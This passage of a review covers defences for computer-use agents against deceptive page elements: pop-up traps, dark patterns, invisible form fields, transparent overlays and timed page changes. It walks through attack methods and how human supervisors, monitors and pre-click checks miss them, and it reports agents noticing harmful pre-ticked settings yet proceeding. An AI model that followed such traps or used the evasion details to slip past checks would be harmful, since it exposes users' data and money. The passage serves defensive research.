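Tests of the individual parts gave weaker results than those in the table. In one, the trained evaluator passed 55.9% of cases and approved a trap in 9.75%. Removing the heavy penalty for approving traps raised the second figure to 27.5%. In a commercial model that had received no training, the written guidance lowered the trap rate only from 25.0% to 19.4%, a relative reduction similar to that of the long warning against pop-ups.

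Some of the reported numbers are hard to reconcile. According to the description of the experiment, each task was limited to three steps, yet the agents without DUDE averaged 16 to 29. The headline claim that DUDE reduces susceptibility by 53.8% doesn't match any single comparison in the results. The large effect on UI-TARS is probably real, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to base a product's safety on.

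### Turning up layers inside the model

Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *LaSM*, changed the agent's model directly, without retraining it. Their method, which they presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, strengthens some of the layers through which a model processes its input. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different places in the screenshot and text, and a part called an MLP, which transforms the result. If X is what enters the layer, the modified layer computes:

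X′ = X + α · Attention(Norm(X))

X_next = X′ + α · MLP(Norm(X′))

Norm rescales the values to a standard range, and α = 1 gives the original model. In practice, the researchers multiplied all the weight matrices in both parts by α. The attention output passes through two of these matrices in turn, so α = 1.1 increases it by about 21%, rather than the 10% expected from the equations.

Yan and colleagues chose the layers mostly by trial and error. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, attention to the pop-up's buttons differed most between right and wrong answers in layers 21 to 26, but strengthening those layers made the model worse. They then strengthened all the layers and narrowed the range from each end, keeping each change that made the model close more pop-ups. They ended up with layers 7 to 18.

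They tested the method on 2,400 screenshots, made by adding 12 styles of pop-up to 200 screens. The model passed if it chose the cross that closed the pop-up. The table shows its pass rates for pop-ups with text unrelated and related to the user's request.

| Defence | Qwen2-VL-7B, unrelated / related | LLaVA-v1.6-13B, unrelated / related |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% / 14.8% | 68.6% / 60.8% |
| Warning to ignore pop-ups | 39.5% / 42.8% | 28.7% / 38.4% |
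| Preference training | 15.9% / 10.5% | 52.3% / 44.9% |
| LaSM | 66.4% / 68.3% | 81.2% / 78.0% |
| Reasoning prompt | 96.3% / 92.7% | 84.7% / 75.2% |
| Reasoning prompt and LaSM | 100% / 99.8% | 86.9% / 90.3% |

The paper's introduction gives different figures for LaSM, including 100% for LLaVA in every setting, which this table contradicts.

Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, made both models more vulnerable than they were with no defence. Yan and colleagues think the training made the models more inclined to complete the task, and so more likely to press a button that seemed to fit the request.

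LaSM needs access to the model's weights and careful tuning. In one test on Qwen, the success rate was 95% at α = 1.10 but 29% at 1.05 and 16% at 1.30. The best setting also differs between models, and the gains on some newer ones were modest. MAI-UI-8B, for example, went from 15% to 30%.

### When every screen contains a trap

The reasoning prompt beat LaSM in three of the four comparisons, but it required little reasoning. It instructed the model to try closing the page if nothing on it was useful. Every screen in the test had a pop-up, and closing it was always the right answer, so a program that pressed the cross whatever the screen showed would have scored 100%.

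The supplement to *LaSM* acknowledges this problem. The researchers built a second test in which pop-ups appeared alongside legitimate controls. They report that the prompt was significantly less reliable there, but not by how much.

LaSM also did worse in the second test, which used 224 phone tasks that the model OS-Atlas-Pro-7B had completed without error, each with one pop-up added. With LaSM, the model closed 42% to 59% of the pop-ups, depending on where they appeared, compared with 20% to 39% without it. On an earlier set of screens that all had pop-ups, LaSM had raised the same model's rate from 13% to 85%. The supplement's description of LaSM as consistently effective is hard to reconcile with those figures.

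When the pop-ups were at the top of the screen, LaSM raised the number of completed tasks from 42 to 68, but the model had completed all 224 before the researchers added the pop-ups.

*LaSM* also reports a negligible loss of normal performance, because the success rate over all steps fell only from 80.0% to 78.7%. This rate combines 224 pop-up steps with 687 ordinary ones. The model closed about 50 more pop-ups with LaSM, so it must have made more mistakes on the ordinary steps for the total to fall. If the published rates cover the same steps, success on the ordinary steps fell from nearly 100% to about 91%. The results for pop-ups in the middle and at the bottom of the screen imply a similar drop.

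A loss like that matters because most screens contain no traps. A defence that blocks 95% of traps and wrongly blocks 5% of good clicks would score 95% on a test made up entirely of traps. But if one click in 1,000 is a trap, it would block about 50 good clicks for every trap it stopped, and its users would probably switch it off.

A login window or a prompt to save a file may be part of the task, and a model that has learned to close every pop-up will fail at such tasks. LaSM does not distinguish these useful pop-ups from harmful ones. It also failed in other cases. For example, the model tended to follow a pop-up's instructions when the screen was nearly empty, and it nearly always kept typing when a pop-up interrupted it.

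### People watching an agent

A user supervising the agent might notice traps that the model misses. Tang and colleagues tested this with dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. They built 16 websites imitating shops, social media and video services, and put a different dark pattern on each.

The researchers first tested six agents without supervision. Four ran on Browser Use, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the other two were Anthropic's computer-use agent and OpenAI's Operator. All six resisted false urgency, claims of scarcity and attempts to shame the user, but often by luck. GPT-4o, for instance, avoided an emotionally worded offer only because it picked the first item at a reasonable price.

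Agents also sometimes noticed a problem without correcting it. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek saw that a box for sharing information was already ticked and left it ticked. Claude also saw a duplicate item in the shopping basket and went on to the checkout. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' focus on finishing the task, which made any extra protective step seem unnecessary.

Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the dark patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five. In the second part of the study, 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. When supervising, they watched a recording, which they could pause, allow to continue or skip if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

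The table shows how often people avoided the dark patterns that gave them the most trouble. Each percentage is based on roughly 10 to 12 people.

| Dark pattern | People alone | People supervising Operator | Operator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% | Asked the user |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% | Asked the user |
| Harmful setting switched on by default | 33.3% | 80.0% | Asked the user |
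| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% | Asked the user |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% | Asked the user |
| Extra item slipped into the basket | 70.0% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Link that leads somewhere unexpected | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided it |

Across all 16 patterns, people alone averaged 72% and people supervising averaged 85%. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but four of those were ties. People supervising did better in 10 tasks and worse in two, and the groups were so small that either of the two worse results could easily be chance.

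Operator asked the user about five patterns, the same five that people handled worst by themselves. Asking was sensible, but it left the hardest decisions to someone quite likely to get them wrong. Most supervisors still accepted the registration that seemed compulsory, and participants described such requests as normal on websites.

Supervision helped largely because people became cautious. They often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, even if they hadn't spotted the dark pattern. Every website in the test had a dark pattern, so stopping was a safe choice, just as closing the window was in the pop-up test. On websites without dark patterns, the same caution would leave many tasks unfinished.

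Participants also reported noticing no dark pattern more often when supervising the agent (66% of cases) than when working alone (59%). Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed the manipulation around the others, a pattern the researchers call attentional tunnelling. Eight described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and 13 said they had to guess the agent's reasons.

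Tang and colleagues recommend marking the agent's reasoning on the web page itself and showing the user which options and warnings it considered before asking for approval. They did not test these ideas. A recording is easier to supervise in some ways than a real agent, because nobody's money is at stake and an hour-long session leaves less time to get bored. People at home might watch the first few orders closely and then stop paying attention.

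### What a supervisor can't see

A careful person could have found all of these dark patterns on the page, but looking harder at the screen doesn't help much with an invisible element. If a transparent layer over "Place order" intercepts the click, the supervisor still sees the agent click in the right place. The DUDE evaluator has the same problem because it judges a coordinate on a screenshot, and its developers acknowledge that it can't detect hidden scripts with no visible effect.

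Approval requests may not help either. If the agent asks whether to enter the shopper's name in the name field, the shopper will say yes, whether the agent has selected the real field or an invisible copy. Liao and colleagues recommend close supervision whenever a task involves personal information, but a supervisor would have seen almost no sign of the attack on their best-disguised pages.

A shopper supervising the agent might notice some traces afterwards. The genuine name field could still be empty after the agent reports filling it in, or a log might show the agent typing into a phone field that isn't on the screen. To notice the phone entry, the shopper would have to switch between the log and the page to compare them, and Tang and colleagues' participants found that kind of switching difficult. By then the page may already have sent the phone number elsewhere.

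## Tests of checks made just before a click

Unlike a human supervisor, software can inspect a page's code as well as its picture in the fraction of a second before an agent clicks. Ordinary browser automation tools already include some checks of this kind, which their makers added to keep website tests from failing for trivial reasons. Researchers have built others specifically for agents. None of the checks covers every kind of phantom element, and researchers have measured how many attacks they stop much more thoroughly than how many legitimate clicks they block.

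### Is the element visible?

The shopper's agent would not have typed into the off-screen phone field if its software had refused to use anything a person couldn't see. Playwright checks visibility and other conditions before acting. According to Playwright's *Auto-waiting*, the target of a click must be visible, enabled, no longer moving, and the element that would receive the click. If a check fails, Playwright keeps trying until all the checks pass or a time limit runs out.

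Playwright's checks offer little protection against invisible form fields. It counts an element with zero opacity as visible. Its command for filling in a field requires the field to be visible, enabled and editable, but includes no hit test. The invisible name fields in Liao and colleagues' experiment accepted text and had ordinary bounding boxes, so they would presumably have passed. Playwright runs no checks before commands that send individual keystrokes. These choices are reasonable in a tool for developers testing their own websites.

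An agent's developer could write a stricter check that also considers opacity, position and size. Running this check when the agent types, instead of deleting hidden elements from the page beforehand, would let the agent still read the hidden word "Delete" that names a dustbin button. The check would still block the transparent checkboxes and file-upload controls that honest designers use, unless the developer applied it only to text fields. A check limited to text fields would cover the fields most likely to leak personal data, but its false-alarm rate on ordinary sites is unknown.

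Even the strictest visibility check does not stop an agent from pressing a decoy control or a button under a transparent layer, because both are visible.

### Do the tree and the screenshot agree?

Software could check an agent's two inputs against each other by cropping the screenshot to the browser's coordinates for an element, reading any text there and comparing it with the element's name in the accessibility tree. The button that shows "Place order" but has the accessible name "Save for later" would fail this check. An invisible field would probably fail too, since the cropped image would show an empty space or something unrelated.

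Vardanyan's agent uses both the accessibility tree and screenshots, but mostly for different jobs. Its software supplies a new tree after each action, and the model requests a screenshot only if something seems to be missing. If the model then needs to click on part of the picture, a separate vision model outlines the clickable regions and lists them in the same format as the tree. Most steps are fast and inexpensive because they don't need a screenshot. But the agent uses screenshots to fill gaps in the tree, not to check what the tree already contains, so a false label on an otherwise normal button gives it no reason to request one.

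There is little direct evidence on how well a systematic comparison of the two inputs would work. The Android experiments with hidden text showed that a model may receive both inputs without comparing them, so ordinary software would have to make the comparison or force the model to make it. The comparison would raise false alarms on legitimate pages, where the two inputs often differ, and could miss a transparent layer that appears in neither.

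### Would the element receive the click?

A hit test can find that layer, and it is the only one of these checks backed by a formal standard. The standard is WebDriver, a W3C Recommendation that defines how one program can control a browser. According to a Mozilla bug report, a browser following WebDriver should return an "element click intercepted" error if another element covers the centre of the visible part of the target. The Playwright library includes a similar hit test, but it follows the library's own rules.

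According to a discussion among Mozilla developers, the software that carries out WebDriver commands in Firefox gets all the elements at the target's centre from the browser and compares the frontmost one with the target. In one example from Mozilla, the resulting error message identifies the link the program was trying to click, the coordinates of the click, and the other link blocking it. An agent that received such a message could look at the page again or ask the user what to do.

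Chrome's equivalent aims at the middle of the element's first box. Chrome for Developers' *Clicking issues* says that if Chrome reports the element as not clickable at that point, a user most likely couldn't click it there either.

A hit test works equally well whether the transparent layer appeared a second ago or was there when the page loaded. This gives it an advantage over any check that compares the page before and after.

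The software must be able to identify the element the agent intended to click. An element-level action already specifies that element. With a coordinate action, the hit test can return the element at that position, but something still has to determine whether it is the intended one. For agents such as Midscene, which choose an element but click by position, developers could fairly easily compare the chosen element with the one the hit test returns.

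A decoy button would pass a hit test, and so would an invisible field that receives its own clicks. A hit test inside a web page also can't detect another program's window in front of the browser.

False alarms occur even on pages with no deceptive elements. WebdriverIO's *click*, from an older version of the testing tool's documentation, warns that a header or footer fixed to the edge of the window can cover an element after the page scrolls to it. Its suggested remedies include removing the obstruction. A person testing their own site can do that safely, but an agent might remove a warning or a request for consent. In another case, Mozilla developers found that the hit test gave the wrong result for an ordinary link containing a paragraph, so the software refused a click that would have worked. Developers using Playwright can get around such problems with an option that forces the click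 without a hit test. An agent that writes its own Playwright code could presumably use this option too.

Playwright's waiting creates a different problem. Its documentation gives the example of a disabled "Sign Up" button that the page replaces with an enabled one after checking a username. Playwright waits and then clicks the replacement. Developers want this in a website test, but for an agent the wait lengthens the observation-to-action gap, and the button that passes the checks may differ from the one the agent saw. Playwright also requires the element to have stopped moving, but that doesn't prevent this, because the element only has to keep the same box for two consecutive animation frames. A subscription offer that opens three seconds after the agent's screenshot will have stopped moving long before the click arrives.

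### Has anything changed since the agent looked?

The simplest way to detect an outdated action is to number the agent's observations. In Vardanyan's system, "1:10" means element 10 in snapshot 1, and an action that uses this reference fails if the page is on snapshot 2. Without the snapshot number, the agent could choose element 10 when it was "Cancel" and click it after it had become "Delete". The check detects a change to the page only if the snapshot number changes too. Vardanyan describes new snapshots after each of the agent's actions, so a pop-up that appears by itself between actions might not change the number.

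Jiang and colleagues instead monitor the page continuously while the agent thinks. Their method, which they call pre-execution validation, uses two tools that browsers already provide:

- A mutation observer records elements added or removed, changes to text, and changes to selected attributes, such as a link's address, an accessible name or whether a control is disabled. It also covers embedded frames from the same site.
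- A resize observer records changes in the size of visible elements. The software adds elements to its list as they scroll into view and drops them as they leave.

Monitoring starts when the agent observes the page. Just before the action, the software checks both records. If M is the set of recorded changes to the DOM and R is the set of size changes, the rule is:

if M ∪ R is empty, act; otherwise, abort and alert the user

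According to the paper's introduction, the software decides whether a change could affect the pending action, but the algorithm aborts after any recorded change. Its only allowance for harmless changes is that the observers don't record some of them, such as a new background colour. It isn't always easy to tell which styling changes are harmless, since some affect what receives a click.

Jiang and colleagues added this check to OpenAI's sample agent, which had failed all 14 of their test cases. They ran each case 10 times and counted it as failed if the agent went wrong in any run. With the check, the agent failed none of the cases. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with the model's typical processing time of 5 to 15 seconds.

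A page can still change after the check and before the click. Jiang and colleagues measured this remaining gap at about 0.13 seconds. They also estimated an attacker's chance of hitting it. Suppose the agent's thinking time is equally likely to be anything from a to b seconds, and the remaining gap is w seconds. If w is shorter than b − a, an attacker who schedules one change has at best this chance of success:

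p = w / (b − a)

With thinking times of 10 to 15 seconds, p is 0.13/5, or 2.6%, so the model predicted about 26 successes in 1,000 trials. In a stress test with 1,000 trials for each strategy, the attack succeeded only twice when the change always came after 13 seconds and three times when it came at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that real delays don't follow the model exactly, and an attacker who tried repeatedly would often trigger an abort and alert the user.

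The 0% result shows that the agent stopped making the wrong move, but not that it finished its tasks. On a page where Apple's share price changes every few seconds, an agent that thinks for 10 seconds may never be allowed to answer. Jiang and colleagues admit that advertisements that refresh and other moving parts of a page can cause needless pauses, but they don't report how often this happens.

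A rough calculation suggests that false alarms could be very frequent. If a page replaces an advertisement every 30 seconds and the agent needs 10 seconds for each action, about a third of its actions will coincide with a replacement. Assuming the interruptions are independent, the chance of completing 10 actions without one is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. There may be fewer false alarms if advertisements change inside another site's frame, where the monitor may not detect them, but it could then also miss a change in an embedded payment form.

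An agent could look at the page again after an abort instead of alerting the user, but if the page never stopped changing, the agent could keep looking until it ran out of steps. A narrower rule might abort the click only when the target or whatever lies on top of it changes. Most advertisements would then not trigger an abort, but the agent would also miss a ticket price that rose elsewhere on the page.

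Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close the remaining gap. A browser might briefly freeze part of a page, or accept a click with a condition attached, such as the identity and position of the intended button, and carry it out only if the condition still held. Current browsers offer no general way to do either. Jiang and colleagues also propose having a language model judge the result after each action. This could catch a mistake before it led to others, but it would require an extra observation and model response at every step, and it would come too late to stop a payment.

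### Comparing two screenshots

Xu's defence works on the whole desktop, including other programs' windows, which a monitor inside a web page can't detect. Just before a click, the defence takes a new screenshot and compares it with the one the agent used.

The patch check compares a 160-by-160-pixel square centred on the planned click. It uses the structural similarity index, a score that is 1 for identical images and falls as their patterns of light and dark differ more. The software aborts the click if the score is below 0.92.

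The screen check covers everything outside that square. It counts a pixel as changed if its brightness differs by more than 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, and aborts the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed.

The window check compares the lists of open windows at the two moments and aborts the click if a new window's title suggests a security warning.

Together, these checks add less than 0.1 seconds to the agent's delay. Xu chose them partly because using a second language model to inspect the screen would add about five seconds, nearly doubling the delay.

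With Claude Opus 4.6, the defence stopped all 180 trials with visible overlays, of which 135 used full-screen windows, banners or dialogs and 45 used the pre-placed window over "Place Order". With a transparent layer over the page, it stopped only one of 45 trials, by chance.

On Xu's test page, Claude aimed at x = 140, y = 247 to click "Place Order". The table shows how each check handles this click after an attacker has covered the button with a window or the page with a transparent layer.

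| Check | Attacker's window | Transparent layer |
|---|---|---|
| Patch around the click | Similarity about 0.54, so it stops the click | Similarity about 1.0, so the click passes |
| Rest of the screen | About 0.35% changed by calculation, so it should stop the click | About 0% changed, so the click passes |
| List of windows | The hidden window was already on the list, so the click passes | The layer belongs to the page and opens no window, so the click passes |

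The patch check catches the window because a red box has replaced most of what was around the button. The transparent layer changes no pixels, so adjusting the thresholds cannot help. Xu acknowledges this limit and suggests adding a check of the page's DOM. That could detect a layer that had only just become active, but if the layer was active from the start, the two versions of the page would match, and a hit test would be better.

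The 0.35% in the table comes from the coordinates in the paper. The attacker's window extended from x = 100 to 310, but the patch ended at x = 220, leaving a strip of 90 by 80 pixels outside the patch, about 0.35% of the remaining screen. Xu writes that the change was confined to the patch and that the screen check would have missed it. This seems to be a mistake, and the screen check would have worked as a backup, unless that part of the page was already about as bright as the window. The window check was not needed for any of the 180 successes, because the screen check also caught the only kind of overlay that the window check could detect.

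Results with other models were similar. The defence stopped every trial with the pre-placed window for GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus. With the full-screen window, it missed one of Qwen's 45 trials, a success rate of 97.8%, although the paper gives 99.3%. In that trial, Qwen took so long that the attacker's window had already closed.

Xu describes the patch threshold of 0.92 as leaving a wide safety margin, with attacks scoring no higher than 0.632. But scores reported later for the pre-placed window reach 0.89, just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would reduce false alarms but could let some of these attacks through.

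### Zero false alarms in 30 trials

Xu reports no false alarms, but in only 30 harmless trials. A defence that wrongly stopped 9% of clicks would still have about a 6% chance of producing that result. At that rate, a task with 20 clicks would have an 85% chance of at least one needless stop.

The attack trials give better evidence about false alarms. With Claude, the defence stopped one transparent-layer trial because an ordinary browser animation, not the layer, had changed 0.4% of the screen, twice the limit. Xu reports one such accidental stop in 45 trials for each of the three models, or three in 135. These stops were in effect false alarms, at a rate of about 2% per click. At that rate, 30 trials would have roughly an even chance of producing no false alarms, and a task with 20 clicks would have about a one in three chance of being interrupted.

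False alarms are probably more common on real desktops. Xu set the limits on a clean Ubuntu system, where a blinking cursor or a clock changed less than 0.05% of the pixels per second. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the 0.2% limit for changes outside the patch is an area of about 64 by 64 pixels. A playing video, a rotating advertisement or an incoming chat message could easily exceed it. Xu recommends recalibrating the limits for another desktop with about 30 harmless trials, which is too few to measure a false-alarm rate of a few percent.

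The pixel limits also have little to do with how important a change is. A rise in a ticket price would change only a few digits, and the defence could miss it if the price was far enough from the "Buy" button. Jiang and colleagues' monitor would record the new price, but it would record a new visitor count or weather forecast in the same way.

### Does the target fit the task?

A click can reach the element the agent chose and still be a bad idea. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested a check that looks for danger in both the click's target and the agent's stated reason for clicking. The title refers to an old computer security problem in which someone tricks a program into misusing its authority. An agent can misuse its authority if it misreads the screen, if the screen changes, or if malicious software alters the screenshot before the model receives it.

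One test used an altered screenshot of a mock security dashboard. Malicious software in the agent's own system swapped the images of a harmless "Acknowledge Alert" button and an administrator's button for resetting credentials. A model that read the screenshot correctly would therefore choose the wrong position. The test did not include a model, so it shows that the position led to the administrator's button, but not how often an agent would click there. It also shows why the check must receive the real screen directly, since comparing two altered screenshots would not reveal the swap.

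For each click, one classifier receives a picture of the area around the target, 100 by 100 pixels in size. Another receives the model's written reason. Each turns its input into a list of 384 numbers and compares it with stored examples of dangerous and safe actions. In simplified notation, a classifier raises an alarm for an input x if:

max cos(f(x), f(d)) > max cos(f(x), f(s))

Here f produces the list of numbers, d ranges over the dangerous examples and s over the safe ones. The cosine measures similarity, so an input counts as dangerous if its closest match is a dangerous example. In the basic version, an alarm from either classifier blocks the click. The check takes about 14 milliseconds on a powerful data-centre processor.

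The largest test used 260 screenshots from 26 professional programs, with one correct click and three wrong ones simulated on each, for a total of 1,040 clicks. The best combination of the two classifiers blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones. The picture classifier alone blocked most of the wrong clicks. Adding the text classifier blocked another 34 without blocking any more correct ones.

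Three quarters of these clicks were wrong, a much higher share than a useful agent would normally get wrong. If an agent got one click in 20 wrong, then in 1,000 clicks the check would block about 44 wrong ones and 106 correct ones. The test may also have been easier than it sounds, because the paper's discussion of the errors suggests that the wrong clicks landed at random places. If so, the classifier could often succeed by telling a control from the background.

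The picture classifier doesn't receive the user's request, and the text classifier doesn't receive the target, so neither directly tests whether the button suits the task. For example, a green button for a paid subscription could look safe in the picture, and the agent's stated reason, that it is completing the order, could also seem harmless.

Liu and colleagues also tested 20 cases with plain grey buttons, such as "Send" and "Confirm", that looked the same whether the action was dangerous or safe. The text classifier caught all 10 dangerous cases and the picture classifier caught none. But the reasons given for those dangerous clicks openly described actions such as sending stolen data. An agent misled by a decoy or a redirected click hasn't detected a problem, so its reason will sound harmless. The text classifier is better suited to an agent that follows a malicious instruction and describes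 what it is doing.

In another 13 desktop scenarios, the check blocked all seven harmful actions. But the researchers credit only one of these blocks to a real mismatch, where the agent was about to press "Install Now" instead of "Cancel". In the other six, the button looked dangerous in any situation. The check also blocked two of the six safe actions, sending a legitimate email and deleting a file at the user's request. The buttons for these looked exactly like those in the harmful versions.

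### Keeping the examples useful

The stored examples need regular attention. The researchers started with 10 descriptions of dangerous actions and 10 of safe ones. Adding 10 of each made an earlier version worse, cutting the number of safe actions it allowed from three out of six to one. With only six actions, the exact rates mean little, but the drop shows that more examples don't automatically help. That version compared each action with the average of each set. When it was changed to use the closest single example instead, it allowed four of the six safe actions with the original descriptions, but only three with the longer list.

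Examples that work in one setting can fail completely in another. When Liu and colleagues used examples from a different benchmark to judge instructions for desktop tasks, the classifier rejected every safe instruction. In the test with professional programs, the text classifier misjudged 24.2% of the correct clicks overall and 60% of those in the video editor Premiere.

A company that uses an agent for a few fixed jobs could write examples for each program and test them after every redesign. That's much less practical for a home user whose agent might visit any website. Xu raises the same objection when presenting his own defence, which needs no examples but has thresholds to maintain.

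### Comparing the checks

The table shows which kinds of phantom element each check can detect. The entries for comparing the tree with the screenshot and for strict visibility checks are expectations based on how browsers work, not test results.

| Check | Hidden element | Decoy control | Click redirection | Added time per action | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict visibility check | Yes | No | No | Not measured | Transparent checkboxes and upload controls |
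| Comparison of tree and screenshot | Often | Only if its labels conflict | Rarely | Another screenshot or model response | Icons, labelling mistakes, captures at different times |
| Hit test | Not if it receives its own clicks | No | Yes, within a web page | Not measured, but only a short browser query | Fixed headers and some nested elements |
| Jiang and colleagues' page monitor | Only if it appears after the agent looks | No | If the page records a relevant change | Under 0.05 seconds | Changing advertisements and data; no rate reported |
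| Xu's screenshot comparison | No | No | Only if the change is visible | Under 0.1 seconds | 0 in 30 harmless trials; 3 accidental stops in 135 others |
| Liu and colleagues' two classifiers | Unlikely | Only if it looks or sounds dangerous | Only if the real target looks dangerous | About 0.014 seconds on a data-centre processor | 11.2% of correct clicks in the largest test |

A hit test and a monitor for changes complement each other. The hit test finds a transparent layer that has been there from the start, and the monitor can catch a price that changed after the agent decided to buy. A strict visibility check for text fields would cover the shopper's phone field. The decoy remains the hardest case because it is visible, receives its own clicks and does not have to change.

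Running several checks also increases interruptions. If five independent checks each wrongly stopped 2% of clicks, together they would wrongly stop almost 10%.

### Confirmation before payment or data entry

Asking the user for confirmation can limit the damage from an agent's wrong click, though it doesn't make the clicks more accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest it for actions that can't be undone. Vardanyan proposes that software block any click on an element whose label contains a word such as "refund" or "delete" unless there is explicit confirmation. He wants ordinary code to enforce this so that the model can't make an exception.

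The button's label is a weak basis for deciding when to ask for confirmation, though, because the website's author writes it and a redirected click may land on a different button, as Operator's did in Jones and colleagues' test. A request from the payment service itself, showing the amount and the recipient, would still appear if the click were redirected.

The agent's software could withhold personal data, such as the shopper's phone number, until the shopper approved its use. The approval request would be more useful if the software also checked whether the field was visible on the page and included the result. A request to enter a phone number seems normal at a checkout, but most people would hesitate if told that the field wasn't visible.

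The page can also change while the user is reading the approval request. A user who takes 20 seconds to answer adds a much longer delay than the agent's own delay between checking and clicking, so the software has to repeat its checks after the approval and before the click. If the amount, recipient or target has changed, the approval no longer applies.

If requests were frequent, people would soon learn to approve them without reading. Limiting them to payments and new disclosures of personal data would help. A shopper placing a single order would then expect one payment request, so a second one, for a subscription, would stand out.
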